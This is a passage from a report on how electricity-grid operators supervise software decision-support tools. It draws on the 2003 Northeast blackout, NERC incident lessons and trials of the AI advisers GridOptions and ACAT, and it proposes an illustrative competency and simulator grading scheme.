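FirstEnergy's alarm system did not warn operators when it failed, so they could discover the fault only by noticing that the alarms had stopped. People are bad at noticing that something hasn't happened, so a technical safeguard is more reliable. A later NERC standard, TOP-010-1, requires transmission operators to have a monitor that warns them when the alarm processor fails.

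The IT staff received automatic pages as the servers failed but didn't tell the operators. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, saw that its processes were running and believed they had fixed it. They didn't check with the control room that alarms were arriving, and no FirstEnergy procedure required it. An assessment of operators wouldn't have covered the IT staff.

The operators would still have needed to be alert even if the IT staff had communicated better. According to NERC, the IT staff didn't know about the alarm failure for at least the first 40 minutes. During that time, only the operators could have noticed it.

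FirstEnergy had contingency analysis but didn't run it routinely, or after a large generator, Eastlake 5, tripped at 13:31. An assessor grading against FirstEnergy's own procedures could therefore have given full marks to an operator who never ran the analysis. Grading can only raise operators to the company's standard, so someone has to check that standard too.

The control room made matters worse. It had no wall map showing which lines were in service, the operators kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall. Each person might have received only one odd report. The task force called the lack of information sharing the most critical factor in the delay in putting the clues together. NERC agrees that communication was poor but doesn't count it as a cause, because it judged that better communication in the control room wouldn't have prevented the blackout. That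 is hard to know, because operators who compared notes at 14:51 would have needed to explain AEP's call, the frozen totals and the failed remote terminals, and a faulty computer system would have explained all three.

All three major lines tripped while carrying loads within their ratings, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. No operator could have corrected that during a shift.

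### Training findings and what came of them

All the FirstEnergy and MISO operators involved held NERC certificates. The certification examination covered basic operations, with little on emergencies. FirstEnergy relied on experience on the job and gave its operators no simulator training or formal preparation for recognising an emergency. The task force concluded that a lack of realistic drills contributed to the operators' poor awareness and to their failure to declare an emergency while they could still intervene.

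In February 2004 NERC directed companies to give real-time staff at least five days of emergency training a year, using realistic simulations. The task force supported this, and the most relevant of its own recommendations was that NERC require operators, IT support staff and their supervisors to be trained to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". This is close to an automation competency for control rooms, and it also covers IT staff, whom an assessment of operators would leave out.

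The task force also wanted an independent panel to consider whether to establish grades of qualification and how to confirm, beyond written tests of their knowledge, that operators can cope with unforeseen situations. Other recommendations included better displays, yearly independent tests of control-room systems, and common definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions.

The legal change went further than the training change. Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout* records that NERC became the official reliability organisation in July 2006 and that compliance became mandatory from June 2007. Before that, NERC couldn't force a company to train anyone. But PER-005-2 doesn't explicitly require training in recognising faulty automation, so companies can still largely choose whether to follow the recommendation closest to a tool-supervision competency.

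### Later failures of control-room tools

Control-room tools still fail. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers failures in energy management systems (EMS), the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. It notes that loss of situational awareness was one of eleven reliability risks NERC had identified that year. NERC also publishes short accounts of individual failures so that other companies can learn from them.

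The most instructive example is an April 2022 entry in NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*. After a company updated its network model, a software fault let the state estimator keep solving with power measurements that had stopped updating. This was harder to notice than the MISO failure because the estimator was still producing new results, so checking when it last ran would not have revealed the fault. An operator would have had to check the age of the measurements or compare a flow with a reading from a neighbouring control room. The relevant behaviour is therefore cross-checking, although noticing that successive estimates were suspiciously alike might also have helped.

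In other cases, having a fallback mattered more. In an entry from September 2022, antivirus software froze the control system's servers, leaving operators without the system. In one from August 2023, a network fault left a company without monitoring for more than 30 minutes, until it switched to its backup control centre. In September 2023, NERC described a model update that caused the software to send invalid instructions to power stations. This resembles an autopilot fault, because the software was acting directly on equipment and the resulting imbalance was visible to anyone monitoring it.

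NERC's entries describe what went wrong with the equipment but not how the operators behaved, so they can't show whether anyone was slow to notice. They do show that the situations calling for these behaviours still occur.

*NERC Lessons Learned* (Dajewski, 2025), a presentation for PJM, describes a failure closer to the human side. Technicians replaced a faulty satellite clock that kept a control system's computers synchronised. Workstations began to show different times, and the next day staff forced the servers to use the new clock and lost monitoring and control. The clock was 1,024 weeks slow, or nearly 20 years. Because the error was a whole number of weeks, the time of day and the weekday could have looked right, and only the date would have shown the error. The lessons include verifying both date and time after such a change, and training real-time staff in what to do when the control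 system is lost. Checking the date was a job for technical staff, as was the cross-check after FirstEnergy's restart.

In another case, a communication failure between control centres caused a loss of monitoring and control. The lessons in PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) are mostly about design, such as redundant equipment and stable data connections, but one is to keep operations staff at the backup centre during routine work.

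### What hindsight adds

The operators had to judge each call as it came, without knowing, as readers of the timeline do, that the alarms had failed and that AEP was right. Nobody has counted how many puzzling calls a control room receives on days when nothing is wrong, so it is impossible to say how strongly the call at 14:32 should have worried them. At 15:19 AEP told FirstEnergy that its equipment had confirmed the trip, but a minute later even AEP decided to treat that record as a "fluke" and look for another explanation.

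Operators also had little reason for alarm at first. The task force found that until 15:05 the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, and FirstEnergy had handled higher demand before. Even a sensible cross-check could mislead, as when the operator checked the line named in the tree crew's report and found it working.

The case was also selected because it ended in a blackout. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before without causing one. Those failures gave the company good reason to prepare its operators for another, but the final report doesn't describe how anyone noticed them. An ordinary assessment session could have revealed the weakness if operators usually took an hour to notice such failures, but it might not have predicted the lapse on 14 August if they usually noticed within minutes.

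A fairer test would be to replay the afternoon of the blackout in a simulator for crews who don't recognise it, with the same silent alarms and the same telephone calls mixed in with ordinary ones. If some crews noticed the alarm failure by 14:30 and others took until 15:42, assessors could grade a real difference in skill. If even well-trained crews took over an hour, the missing alarm and poor displays would be mostly to blame, and more training in noticing that alarms have stopped would help little.

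## A draft competency for supervising decision-support tools

No utility, regulator or research body appears to have published a competency for how grid operators should supervise their tools. The clearest call for one is still the 2003 blackout task force's recommendation that operators and IT staff learn to recognise when automation is behaving abnormally. Several organisations have since published related material that a competency could draw on.

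### Related work

Australia has the training framework most like aviation's. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the country's main power systems, and its *Power System Operators Training Framework (PSOT)* followed complaints at several industry forums about operators' knowledge and training, according to AEMO's *Power Systems Operator National Training Framework* (2021). The PSOT sets common standards so that control-room staff across the industry have the "requisite skills and competencies". That aim could cover supervising software but doesn't mention it.

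In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) list nine generic tasks that affect the reliability of the US grid and fourteen systems and tools that operators depend on. They do not list supervising these tools as a task, although they warn that a failed or degraded tool can stop operators from doing their job. They mostly recommend more automation, including software that helps people evaluate the output of other software. That might well help, but it would give operators another tool to supervise.

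CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on machine learning in grid operation. It warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI affects operations. Choi and colleagues also call for human oversight, along with rigorous testing, but neither statement describes what a good overseer does.

European researchers have concentrated on evaluating the assistants. The AI4REALNET project tests AI for power grids and railways with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and separate protocols measure users' workload, trust and experience. But an operator who follows bad advice without question could report high trust and low workload, so these measures can't show whether the trust was deserved.

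*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) comes closer to describing a competency. It reports that air traffic controllers continually assess whether their colleagues, institutions and tools are trustworthy, and it recommends training controllers in the strengths and limitations of AI agents. If people judge their tools all day, as they do their colleagues, assessors should look for this skill across many tasks.

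### The illustrative draft

The draft below is an illustration based on the aviation and grid cases, and no organisation has adopted it. It follows ICAO's steps for adapting a competency model but stops at the behaviours, because only a company that knows its own tools and procedures can set the standards and conditions. The draft is for system operators in transmission control rooms and doesn't cover software that operates equipment by itself.

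The description is: "Uses decision-support tools within their limits, and relies on their output only as far as the evidence justifies."

| Pilot behaviour | Draft grid behaviour (illustration only) | Example on shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Use suitable guidance and automation | T1. Uses each tool only in the conditions the company has approved it for | Doesn't use a day-ahead planning tool to choose a response to a line that has just tripped |
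| 3.6 Monitor automation and its mode changes | T2. Notices when a tool has stopped, has old data, has failed to solve or has a changed model | Sees that the state estimate is 25 minutes old and asks for a new one before reading the contingency results |
| 7.4 Validate information and check for gross errors | T3. Checks important output against an independent source before acting on it | Compares the temperature behind a mild forecast with a reading from the local airport |
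| 3.5 Choose the level and mode in good time | T4. Chooses in good time between the tool's advice, their own study and escalation | Has too little time for a study, so follows the written procedure and calls the reliability coordinator |
| 3.2 Detect deviations and act | T5. Compares the grid's response with the tool's prediction and acts on the difference | Stops a switching plan when the first step relieves a line much less than predicted |
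| 3.4 Hold the path despite distractions | T6. Keeps supervising the tools while handling other work | Asks a colleague to watch the alarms during a long telephone call |
| None on the automation list | T7. Tells the people who depend on a tool when it is faulty | Warns neighbouring control rooms that contingency analysis is down |
| None on the automation list | T8. Records why they took or refused advice | Logs that they refused advice to cut off customers because a spare generator was available |

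The draft leaves out behaviour 3.3, managing the flight path safely and efficiently, because its grid equivalent would be running the grid well, which all of an operator's other competencies cover. T7 has a precedent in the air traffic controllers' list, which includes coordinating changes in the status of equipment. It also addresses a problem from 2003, when FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that servers were failing and didn't tell the operators.

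T2 covers four faults that look different on screen. An operator can usually tell that a tool has stopped from the time of its last run. Old data are harder to spot, as in the 2022 case, when the state estimator kept solving with frozen measurements. A failed solution is obvious if the screen goes blank, but some displays may keep showing the last good answer. An operator may have no way to see that an engineer has changed the model, so grading someone on noticing a new model is fair only if the company announces it.

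T3 needs the word "important" because operators can't check everything. The value of a check depends on how likely the output is to be wrong ($p$), how likely the check is to reveal the error ($d$) and what it would cost to act on the error ($L$). A check that costs $c$ is worth making when

$$p\,d\,L>c$$

Suppose a forecast has a 2% chance of being badly wrong, a telephone call would reveal the error 80% of the time, and a shortage would cost $500,000. The call is worth about $8,000 on average, far more than a few minutes of an operator's time on a quiet afternoon. Operators won't do this calculation on shift, but it explains why an assessor should expect a check before an operator cancels the start of a power station, but not every time the operator looks at a forecast. A check also helps little if the second source shares the fault. When AEP called FirstEnergy about a tripped line in 2003,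 a FirstEnergy operator looked for alarms, but the alarm system had failed.

For T4, the right choice depends on the time available. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to operators think aloud in two sessions at TenneT, the grid company for the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. As problems got closer to real time, forecasts became less uncertain and time pressure increased. It can be right to explore several plans without committing to any a day ahead, when forecasts disagree, but the operator needs one workable plan when a line trips.

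Running a study therefore isn't always the careful option. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator trial in which the operations manual allowed 15 minutes to correct an emergency low voltage. If a study takes ten minutes and giving the instructions takes four, the operator has one minute to decide whether to run it. Starting it after five minutes would be a bad choice, however good the study is, because the operator would finish giving the instructions four minutes late.

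T5 requires the operator to know what the tool predicted before acting. Suppose a tool predicts that reducing one power station's output will cut the flow on a line from 1,050 MW to 900 MW, but the flow falls only to 1,020 MW. The power station may not have finished responding, or the tool may be working from a wrong record of which lines are in service. The operator should find out why before taking the next step. A gap of 10 MW would not matter if the tool is normally off by 30 MW, so the company has to specify how large a difference matters.

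Operators may like T8 the least of these behaviours, because it means more writing. The company would learn from it whether people refuse a tool's advice for good reasons, and developers would learn what to fix. However, operators who expect a manager to question every refusal may start accepting advice to protect themselves. A company could reduce this risk by also requiring a reason for accepting important advice.

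### Trials of AI advice with operators

Few researchers have tested these tools with people who work in control rooms. TenneT's GridOptions recommends ways to prevent congestion (lines carrying more power than they safely can) within the next 24 hours. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based tools in a transmission control room. The tool shows operators several strategies with evidence for and against each, which its developers expect will make operators less likely to rely on it too much or too little.

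All eight senior operators who used GridOptions worked individually through eleven small tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire about trust. Four completed every task without help, two needed help only with the last tasks, which involved substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The average scores were 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Three of the eight then did some broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. These three rated the tool 92 out of 100 for ease of use and their workload at zero.

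These results show that operators can use GridOptions, but little about supervising it. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. Two of the three operators in the second round were chosen because they had done best in the first. Viebahn also works for TenneT, which has an interest in the tool. The workload of zero suggests that the exercise was much easier than a difficult shift.

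Viebahn and colleagues break the use of GridOptions into twenty steps, from deciding to run an analysis to reading the exact switching actions, and report that the operators they recorded did just what the designers expected. None of the steps involves comparing the tool's output with anything outside the tool, so a company that trained people to follow these steps exactly would be training them to skip T3. The operators may have done such checks elsewhere, since the recordings covered only their work with GridOptions.

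The trial by Wenskovitch and colleagues at PNNL came closer to testing supervision, partly by accident. Their tool, ACAT, combines a neural network with a search procedure. When contingency analysis finds that losing a line or transformer would cause a violation, ACAT recommends a list of actions to prevent it. The researchers built seven scenarios on a simulated network with 118 connection points, and the participant solved each with and without ACAT on different days. He wore a heart monitor to measure his mental effort.

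There was only one participant. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, describe him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of control-room operation, so he wasn't a typical operator on shift. He also got better at the exercises as he went along, which makes the times hard to interpret. In four scenarios he had ACAT on the first attempt and worked without it later:

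| Scenario | Seconds with ACAT, first attempt | Seconds without, later attempt | Violations left with ACAT | Violations left without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost line, risk of voltage collapse | 721 | 605 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost line, contingency analysis fails | 746 | 560 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Lost transformer, voltage collapse | 148 | 289 | 79.0 | 45.6 |
| Lost line, a few overloads | 630 | 417 | 0 | 0 |

The violation score adds up how far each part of the network is outside its limits. ACAT looks slower in three of the four scenarios, but practice alone could explain that. Practice can't explain the slower time in a fifth scenario, which the participant had already solved without ACAT in 468 seconds. He took 918 seconds with ACAT because he ran extra checks on its recommendation. His solution with ACAT changed the network less, though practice may have contributed to that. T3 takes time, and here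 it would have taken him past a 15-minute limit.

The lost-transformer scenario illustrates T5. The participant found a solution in the study program that removed every violation. When he moved to the simulated live grid, he left out one action because he was confident he didn't need it, and the violation score there rose to 79. Neither ACAT nor the study caused the error. Comparing the study's prediction with the live result would have shown the difference immediately.

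In five of the seven scenarios, the participant's average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. ACAT recommended cutting off customers too often, and he solved every scenario without cutting off any. It also identified places by number, while operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation.

His refusals to cut off customers were good supervision, because he had a specific reason and a better solution. Ignoring the tool because it was tedious to read is harder to defend. In the scenario with a few overloads, his first attempt, with ACAT, made smaller changes to the network than his later attempt without it, so the advice may have been worth reading. A trust questionnaire gives a low score for both behaviors, but the record required by T8 would distinguish them.

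*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports further experiments that laboratory staff carried out with ACAT. Operations engineering staff reduced the violation score in 85% of scenarios. In 57% of scenarios, a person with ACAT changed the grid no more than a person without it. In 83%, a person with ACAT changed the grid less than ACAT alone would have.

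The 83% suggests that people improved on the advice, which is a reason to keep a skilled person in charge. The 57% is weak evidence that the advice improved on the people, because it includes ties. Anderson and colleagues' summary doesn't give the number of participants or scenarios. Four out of seven scenarios would be 57%, so the sample may be very small. A smaller change is also not better if a larger one would have left more margin.

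None of these trials deliberately gave operators faulty advice to see whether they would notice, so the evidence on reliance is mostly about people who relied on the tool too little. PNNL (2023) quotes its researcher Tianzhixi Yin as saying that "many operators simply don't trust ML" (machine learning) and that they have experience it can't learn. This distrust fits the ACAT participant's ratings, but it may not last, because operators are probably more suspicious of an experimental tool than they will be of one that has worked well for three years.

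### What belongs in the general list

A company could have a dozen tools and replace several every year, so the competency has to remain valid while the evidence guides change. The simplest test is whether a sentence would still apply if the company replaced the tool. "Notices when a tool has old data" passes and belongs in the competency, while "Opens the second tab to check the weather update" belongs in the evidence guide because it depends on one tool's layout.

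These invented entries show how two guides might apply the same draft behaviours:

| Draft behaviour | Congestion adviser | Demand forecast |
|---|---|---|
| T1. Approved conditions | Uses it only for the next 24 hours | Doesn't use the two-hour forecast to plan tomorrow evening |
| T2. State of the tool | Confirms the day and version of the data before reading any strategy | Treats a forecast that has missed an hourly update as out of date |
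| T3. Independent check | Confirms with the substation that a breaker is available | Compares the forecast with demand on a similar recent day |
| T5. Prediction against result | Checks the loading of the relieved lines after each switching step | Asks for a review if demand is more than 3% off for two updates running |

The entry for T2 under the congestion adviser is based on how GridOptions works. Viebahn and colleagues note that choosing the data source is the only action that determines what all the later screens show. If an operator picks yesterday's data, the tables and substation drawings will agree with one another but describe the wrong day. A trainer with only the general list might not think to test this. Similarly, the hourly limit in the demand forecast's entry would be wrong for a company that updates its forecast every fifteen minutes.

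ACAT shows why T1 needs specific entries too. At the time of the trial, its developers had trained it on line and transformer outages in one network with a fixed layout. If operators at a real company had rearranged a substation, ACAT would have been working outside the conditions it was trained on. An evidence guide could tell operators to disregard ACAT until engineers confirmed that it suited the new layout. Without that entry, operators would have to guess its limits.

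New interfaces may make the general list more important. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose AI agents that run simulation programs, so that trainees can explore how the grid behaves without mastering each program's interface. They also hope the agents will make up for experienced operators' lack of time to mentor newcomers. If this works, knowing which tab to open will matter less. But a trainee who asks an agent a question may not see which program produced the answer or which data it used, so T2 and T3 will become harder to perform.

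### Where the analogy with autopilots breaks down

Pilots supervise automation that a regulator has certified, that works much the same way on every aircraft of a type, and that shows its current mode in a fixed place on the display. Few of the grid's advisory tools have all of these features. Their outputs include lists of actions, curves and tables of strategies. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as a stand-alone tool with a simple interface. An operator checking the state of five such tools may have to look in five places, and some tools may not show their state at all.

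The design of the display affects what a grade would mean. If an operator misses a stalled forecast because the time of the last update is in small type on a second screen, the display deserves much of the blame. Before grading anyone on T2, a company should build a strip showing when each tool last ran, how old its data are and which version of the model is in use. The reason is the same one that makes an alarm monitor a better safeguard than relying on an operator to notice that the alarms have gone silent.

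Tools also change more often than autopilots do. A pilot can rely for years on what they have learned about an aeroplane's modes. An operator who has seen 300 good forecasts has learned something about the model that produced them, but engineers may replace that model overnight, leaving the operator with too much or too little confidence in the new one. ICAO's conversion training would cover a visibly new system, but a retrained model can look exactly like the old one.

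Pilots and grid operators differ most in what they can do without the tool. Pilots who distrust the autopilot can disconnect it and fly, and they practise doing so. Cassiadoro and colleagues say that, for operators to accept a tool, they must similarly be able to take manual control if it malfunctions. That makes sense for software that moves equipment, but a contingency study has no controls to take over. Even the small network in the PNNL trial has 186 lines and transformers, and checking the loss of each one means a separate calculation for the whole network.

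Operators can continue without contingency analysis, but they have to work differently. In the hardest PNNL scenario, the analysis program found no solution, so the participant relied on the written procedures, his own knowledge and, on one of the two attempts, ACAT. He brought the network almost entirely within its limits both times. Without the analysis, an operator can follow procedures, keep lines well below their limits and ask staff in a neighbouring control room what they see. These methods are cautious but less precise. A simulator exercise for T4 should therefore test whether operators know when to accept less precision, and a pilot's hand-flying practice offers little guidance on that.

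Future control rooms may make independent checks harder as well. European grid companies are working towards "hypervision", a single interface that combines data from many tools and recommends actions. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, expects it to reduce the need for constant cross-checking between systems. This would help operators who now consult many screens, and the plan is to let them see the underlying details when necessary. But operators who no longer compare systems every day will have less practice at it when one of them is wrong. Agreement between pieces of information on the screen will also be weaker evidence that they are correct, because the same software will have combined them.

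In one respect, software is easier to supervise on the grid than in the cockpit, because faulty advice has no effect until the operator follows it, whereas an autopilot in the wrong mode is already moving the aeroplane. When time allows, a grid operator can check the advice first, which is why T3 includes the words "before acting on it".

### Is this just situational awareness?

A sceptic could say that the draft renames a skill that control rooms already value. Koster defines situational awareness as an operator's perception and projection of grid states. An operator who knows the state of the grid will notice an out-of-date estimate, and one who can project it forward will notice an implausible forecast. On this view, T2, T3 and T5 are situational awareness, T4 is decision making and T7 is communication. A separate competency would give assessors more forms to fill in and let one mistake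 lower two grades.

An operator can be good at supervising a tool and bad at tracking the state of the grid, or the reverse. Suppose a state estimator stops on a quiet morning and nobody notices for forty minutes. The screen shows 610 MW on a line that is really carrying 612. The operator's picture of the grid is almost perfect, but they have failed to supervise the tool. In a storm, another operator notices within two minutes that the estimator has stopped, warns the neighbouring control rooms and orders a restart. For the next ten minutes this operator doesn't know the flow on several lines, but they have supervised the tool well and know why their picture of the grid is poor.

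An assessor who graded only the accuracy of each operator's picture of the grid would prefer the first operator. But that operator would keep trusting the frozen screen even when it was badly out of date, as FirstEnergy's operators trusted an alarm system that had stopped working. The two operators also need different training, since the second may need to learn how to estimate flows without the estimator.

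The reply depends on a narrow definition of situational awareness, though. ICAO's broader competency for pilots, "situational awareness and management of information", includes checking for gross errors. A company that adopted it could fairly easily include T2, T3 and T5. T1, T4 and T8 would still need a place, because they cover using a tool only within its approved conditions, choosing between advice and a study, and recording the reason. An operator who fully understands the state of the grid can still get these decisions about the tool wrong.

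A company could partly test whether the separation is worth the trouble by grading a few dozen operators on both competencies. If the two grades nearly always matched, it could merge the draft behaviours into situational awareness and lose little. For a fair comparison, the exercises would need to include cases like the quiet morning, where the picture is right but the tool is broken. If every broken tool also produced a visibly wrong picture, the grades would match however different the skills were.

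## Grading the draft competency in a simulator

An instructor could test the illustrative draft in a single simulator session. The exercise, operators and grading scale below are invented. The operator works with a switching adviser. When a line nears its limit, this tool recommends which circuit breakers to open or close to move power elsewhere, and predicts the result. The operator decides whether to follow the recommendation. TenneT's GridOptions works the same way, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* classifies it as assistance under full human control.

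### One frozen reading on a hot afternoon

The session runs in real time from 14:00 to 16:00 on a simulated summer day, with demand rising throughout. The instructor plays everyone on the telephone, including power stations, maintenance crews and the neighbouring control room. The adviser makes ten recommendations, of which nine are sound.

The seeded error begins at 14:20, when the meter on line 2, one of two lines into a city, stops updating. The operator's display and the adviser both keep using its last reading of 700 MW. By 15:10 line 2 is actually carrying 790 MW and line 1 is carrying 870 MW. The limit on each line is 900 MW. The adviser recommends opening a breaker that would move 150 MW from line 1 to line 2. It predicts 850 MW on line 2, but the true figure would be 940 MW.

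A state estimator with enough working meters would probably discard the frozen reading, so the designers would have to feed the adviser directly from the meters or recreate the 2022 case in which an estimator kept solving with old measurements.

The operator can discover the fault in several ways. The adviser has a details panel that gives the age of each reading. The chart for line 2 is flat although demand is rising, and the neighbouring control room has its own meter at the far end of the line. An operator who misses all of this can still notice the fault after opening the breaker, because the display still shows 700 MW instead of the 850 MW the adviser predicted.

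Line 1 will reach its limit at about 15:30. A nearby power station could relieve it by reducing output, but that takes ten minutes, so the operator has until about 15:20 to check the advice and choose.

The instructor's screen shows the true flows next to the ones the operator sees, and logs every panel the operator opens. The session tests seven of the draft's eight behaviours. It doesn't test T1, using a tool only in approved conditions, because all ten recommendations are within those conditions.

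### Three operators and their grades

The European VENN model for pilots has one column for the outcome, but this adaptation has two because an operator can err by accepting faulty advice or by refusing sound advice.

| Grade (illustration only) | Faulty advice | Sound advice | Behaviours shown when required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rejects it for a good reason before acting | Uses it promptly and checks most where most is at stake | All or almost all, always |
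| 4 | Rejects it for a good reason before acting | Uses it, with few needless refusals | Most, regularly |
| 3 | Rejects it before acting, on thin evidence | Mostly uses it | Many, regularly |
| 2 | Acts on it but corrects the result in time, or rejects it without a reason | Hardly checks it, or often refuses it needlessly | Some, occasionally |
| 1 | Acts on it and leaves an unsafe situation | Accepts or refuses it regardless of quality | Few, rarely |

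Suppose the company counts a line as unsafe once it has been over its limit for 15 minutes.

Dana opens the details panel at 15:11 and sees that the reading for line 2 is about 50 minutes old. She telephones the neighbouring control room, where the reading at that end of the line is 790 MW. She rejects the advice and logs her reason, asks the power station to reduce its output, and tells the reliability coordinator that the adviser is unreliable near line 2. She uses eight of the nine sound recommendations and refuses the other because a crew is working near the breaker. During the telephone call she overlooks a minor alarm for four minutes. She gets a 4 because she shows six of the seven behaviours well and falls short only on T6, supervising the tools while handling other work.

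Luis accepts all ten recommendations. He opens the breaker at 15:12, and line 2 goes to about 940 MW. He then compares the display with the prediction, sees 700 where he expected 850, and calls the neighbouring control room. By 15:19 he has closed the breaker again, after seven minutes over the limit. The power station relieves line 1 just in time. He logs the fault and warns the others who use the adviser. He gets a 2 rather than a 3 because he acted on important advice without checking it, although he noticed the mismatch (T5) and dealt with it well. If he had noticed nothing until the neighbours called at 15:35, he would have got a 1.

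Ruth refuses seven recommendations, including the faulty one. She logs "not needed" each time and never opens the details panel. Line 2 stays within its limit. In place of one sound recommendation, she uses her own slower plan, which leaves another line over its limit for six minutes. If the instructor scored only the seeded error, she would do as well as Dana. She gets a 2 because she rejected the bad advice without knowing it was bad.

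Luis and Ruth have the same grade, but he needs to practise checking before he acts, and she needs to practise recognising when the adviser is right.

### When the advice is right

Before 15:10, the instructor could not have told Luis and Dana apart by their results, because both had followed sound advice and kept every line within its limits. Ordinary sessions would rarely reveal the difference either. If one recommendation in a hundred is faulty, an operator who accepts every recommendation has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting through ten without a mistake.

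Instead of seeding an error, the instructor could grade how much an operator checks, whether or not anything is wrong. An experiment with programmers suggests that this would be too generous. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short programs with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. There were 71 such tasks with usable results:

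- in 65, the programmer did some checking beyond the required minimum
- in 40, the checking addressed a risk specific to the task
- in 35, it produced evidence that could have revealed the defect
- in 30, the programmer recognised the defect from that evidence
- in 28, the defect was fixed, twice by another route

An instructor who gave credit for any extra check would have passed people in 92% of the tasks, although they fixed the defect in only 39%. In the grid exercise, useless checks would include running the adviser again or opening another screen that uses the same frozen meter. The instructor should note which check the operator made and whether it could have exposed the fault.

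The programmers' own opinion was no better as a guide. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the defect. Visible activity didn't help either, since those who fixed the defect spent a larger share of the time not typing. An operator who sits still for two minutes may be reading the details panel carefully.

The programmers were doing short tasks and weren't responsible for a power grid. The share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Seeded errors can therefore vary widely in difficulty, and their designers may not know how hard one is until people have tried it.

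### Measures of reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice and found no agreed set of measures. Most of the measures compare a person's decision before seeing the advice with their decision afterwards.

Suppose an operator solves 40 problems over several sessions, writing down a plan for each before the adviser gives its own. Each problem has two possible plans, one right and one wrong. The adviser is right on 30 problems. The operator has already chosen the right plan on 20 of these. On the other ten, the operator switches to the adviser's plan six times and keeps the wrong plan four times. The adviser is wrong on the remaining ten problems. The operator has already chosen the same wrong plan on two of these. On the other eight, the operator keeps the right plan six times and gives it up twice.

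| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final decisions, out of all decisions | 32 of 40, 80% |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice, out of all decisions | 30 of 40, 75% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the adviser's plan, out of all initial disagreements | 8 of 18, 44% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final decisions, out of all initial disagreements | 12 of 18, 67% |
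| Relative AI reliance | Changes to the right plan, out of cases where only the adviser was right | 6 of 10, 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right plans kept, out of cases where only the operator was right | 6 of 8, 75% |
| Over-reliance | Right plans changed to wrong ones, out of all initial disagreements | 2 of 18, 11% |
| Under-reliance | Wrong final decisions despite right advice, out of all initial disagreements | 4 of 18, 22% |

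Accuracy and agreement are the least useful measures for grading. An operator who followed all the advice would be 75% accurate, only five points lower, but would have a relative self-reliance of zero.

The over-reliance rate also depends on the definition. Many studies define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. The operator did that four times out of ten, which gives a rate of 40% instead of 11%. A company comparing its figure with a published one would first have to check that both use the same denominator.

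For numerical advice, another measure is the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the adviser's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If an operator expects a demand of 5,000 MW, the tool forecasts 5,400 MW and the operator settles on 5,300 MW, the weight is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 1.33.) A high weight is good only if the tool's estimate is better than the operator's.

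Most of these measures require a first decision without the adviser, and 20 of the 22 experiments included one. On shift, an operator often sees the problem and the recommendation together. Asking for a plan first would make the exercise less realistic and would probably improve the operator's performance. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think harder about a problem before or while they get help, among the methods that improved reliance. An instructor who used it would measure how well operators judge advice when made to think first.

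The experiments are also a poor source of target scores for a control room. In 20 of the 22, most or all of the participants were lay people, and seven used a simulated AI.

### Hits, false alarms and the lean towards rejection

Signal detection theory uses only the operator's final decision, so the operator can work normally. It separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

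In the grid exercise, a hit is rejecting faulty advice and a false alarm is rejecting sound advice. From the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$, an assessor can calculate

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.8)$ is 0.84. The first result, $d'$, measures how well the operator tells faulty advice from sound advice, and is 0 if the operator can't tell them apart. The second, $c$, is negative for an operator who tends to reject advice and positive for one who tends to accept it.

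| | Hits | False alarms | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Operator B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.64 | −0.25 | 1.90 | −0.70 |

Operator B is slightly worse than Operator A at telling faulty advice from sound advice. B catches more of the faulty advice by rejecting a lot of advice of both kinds, so a grade based only on faulty advice caught would favor B.

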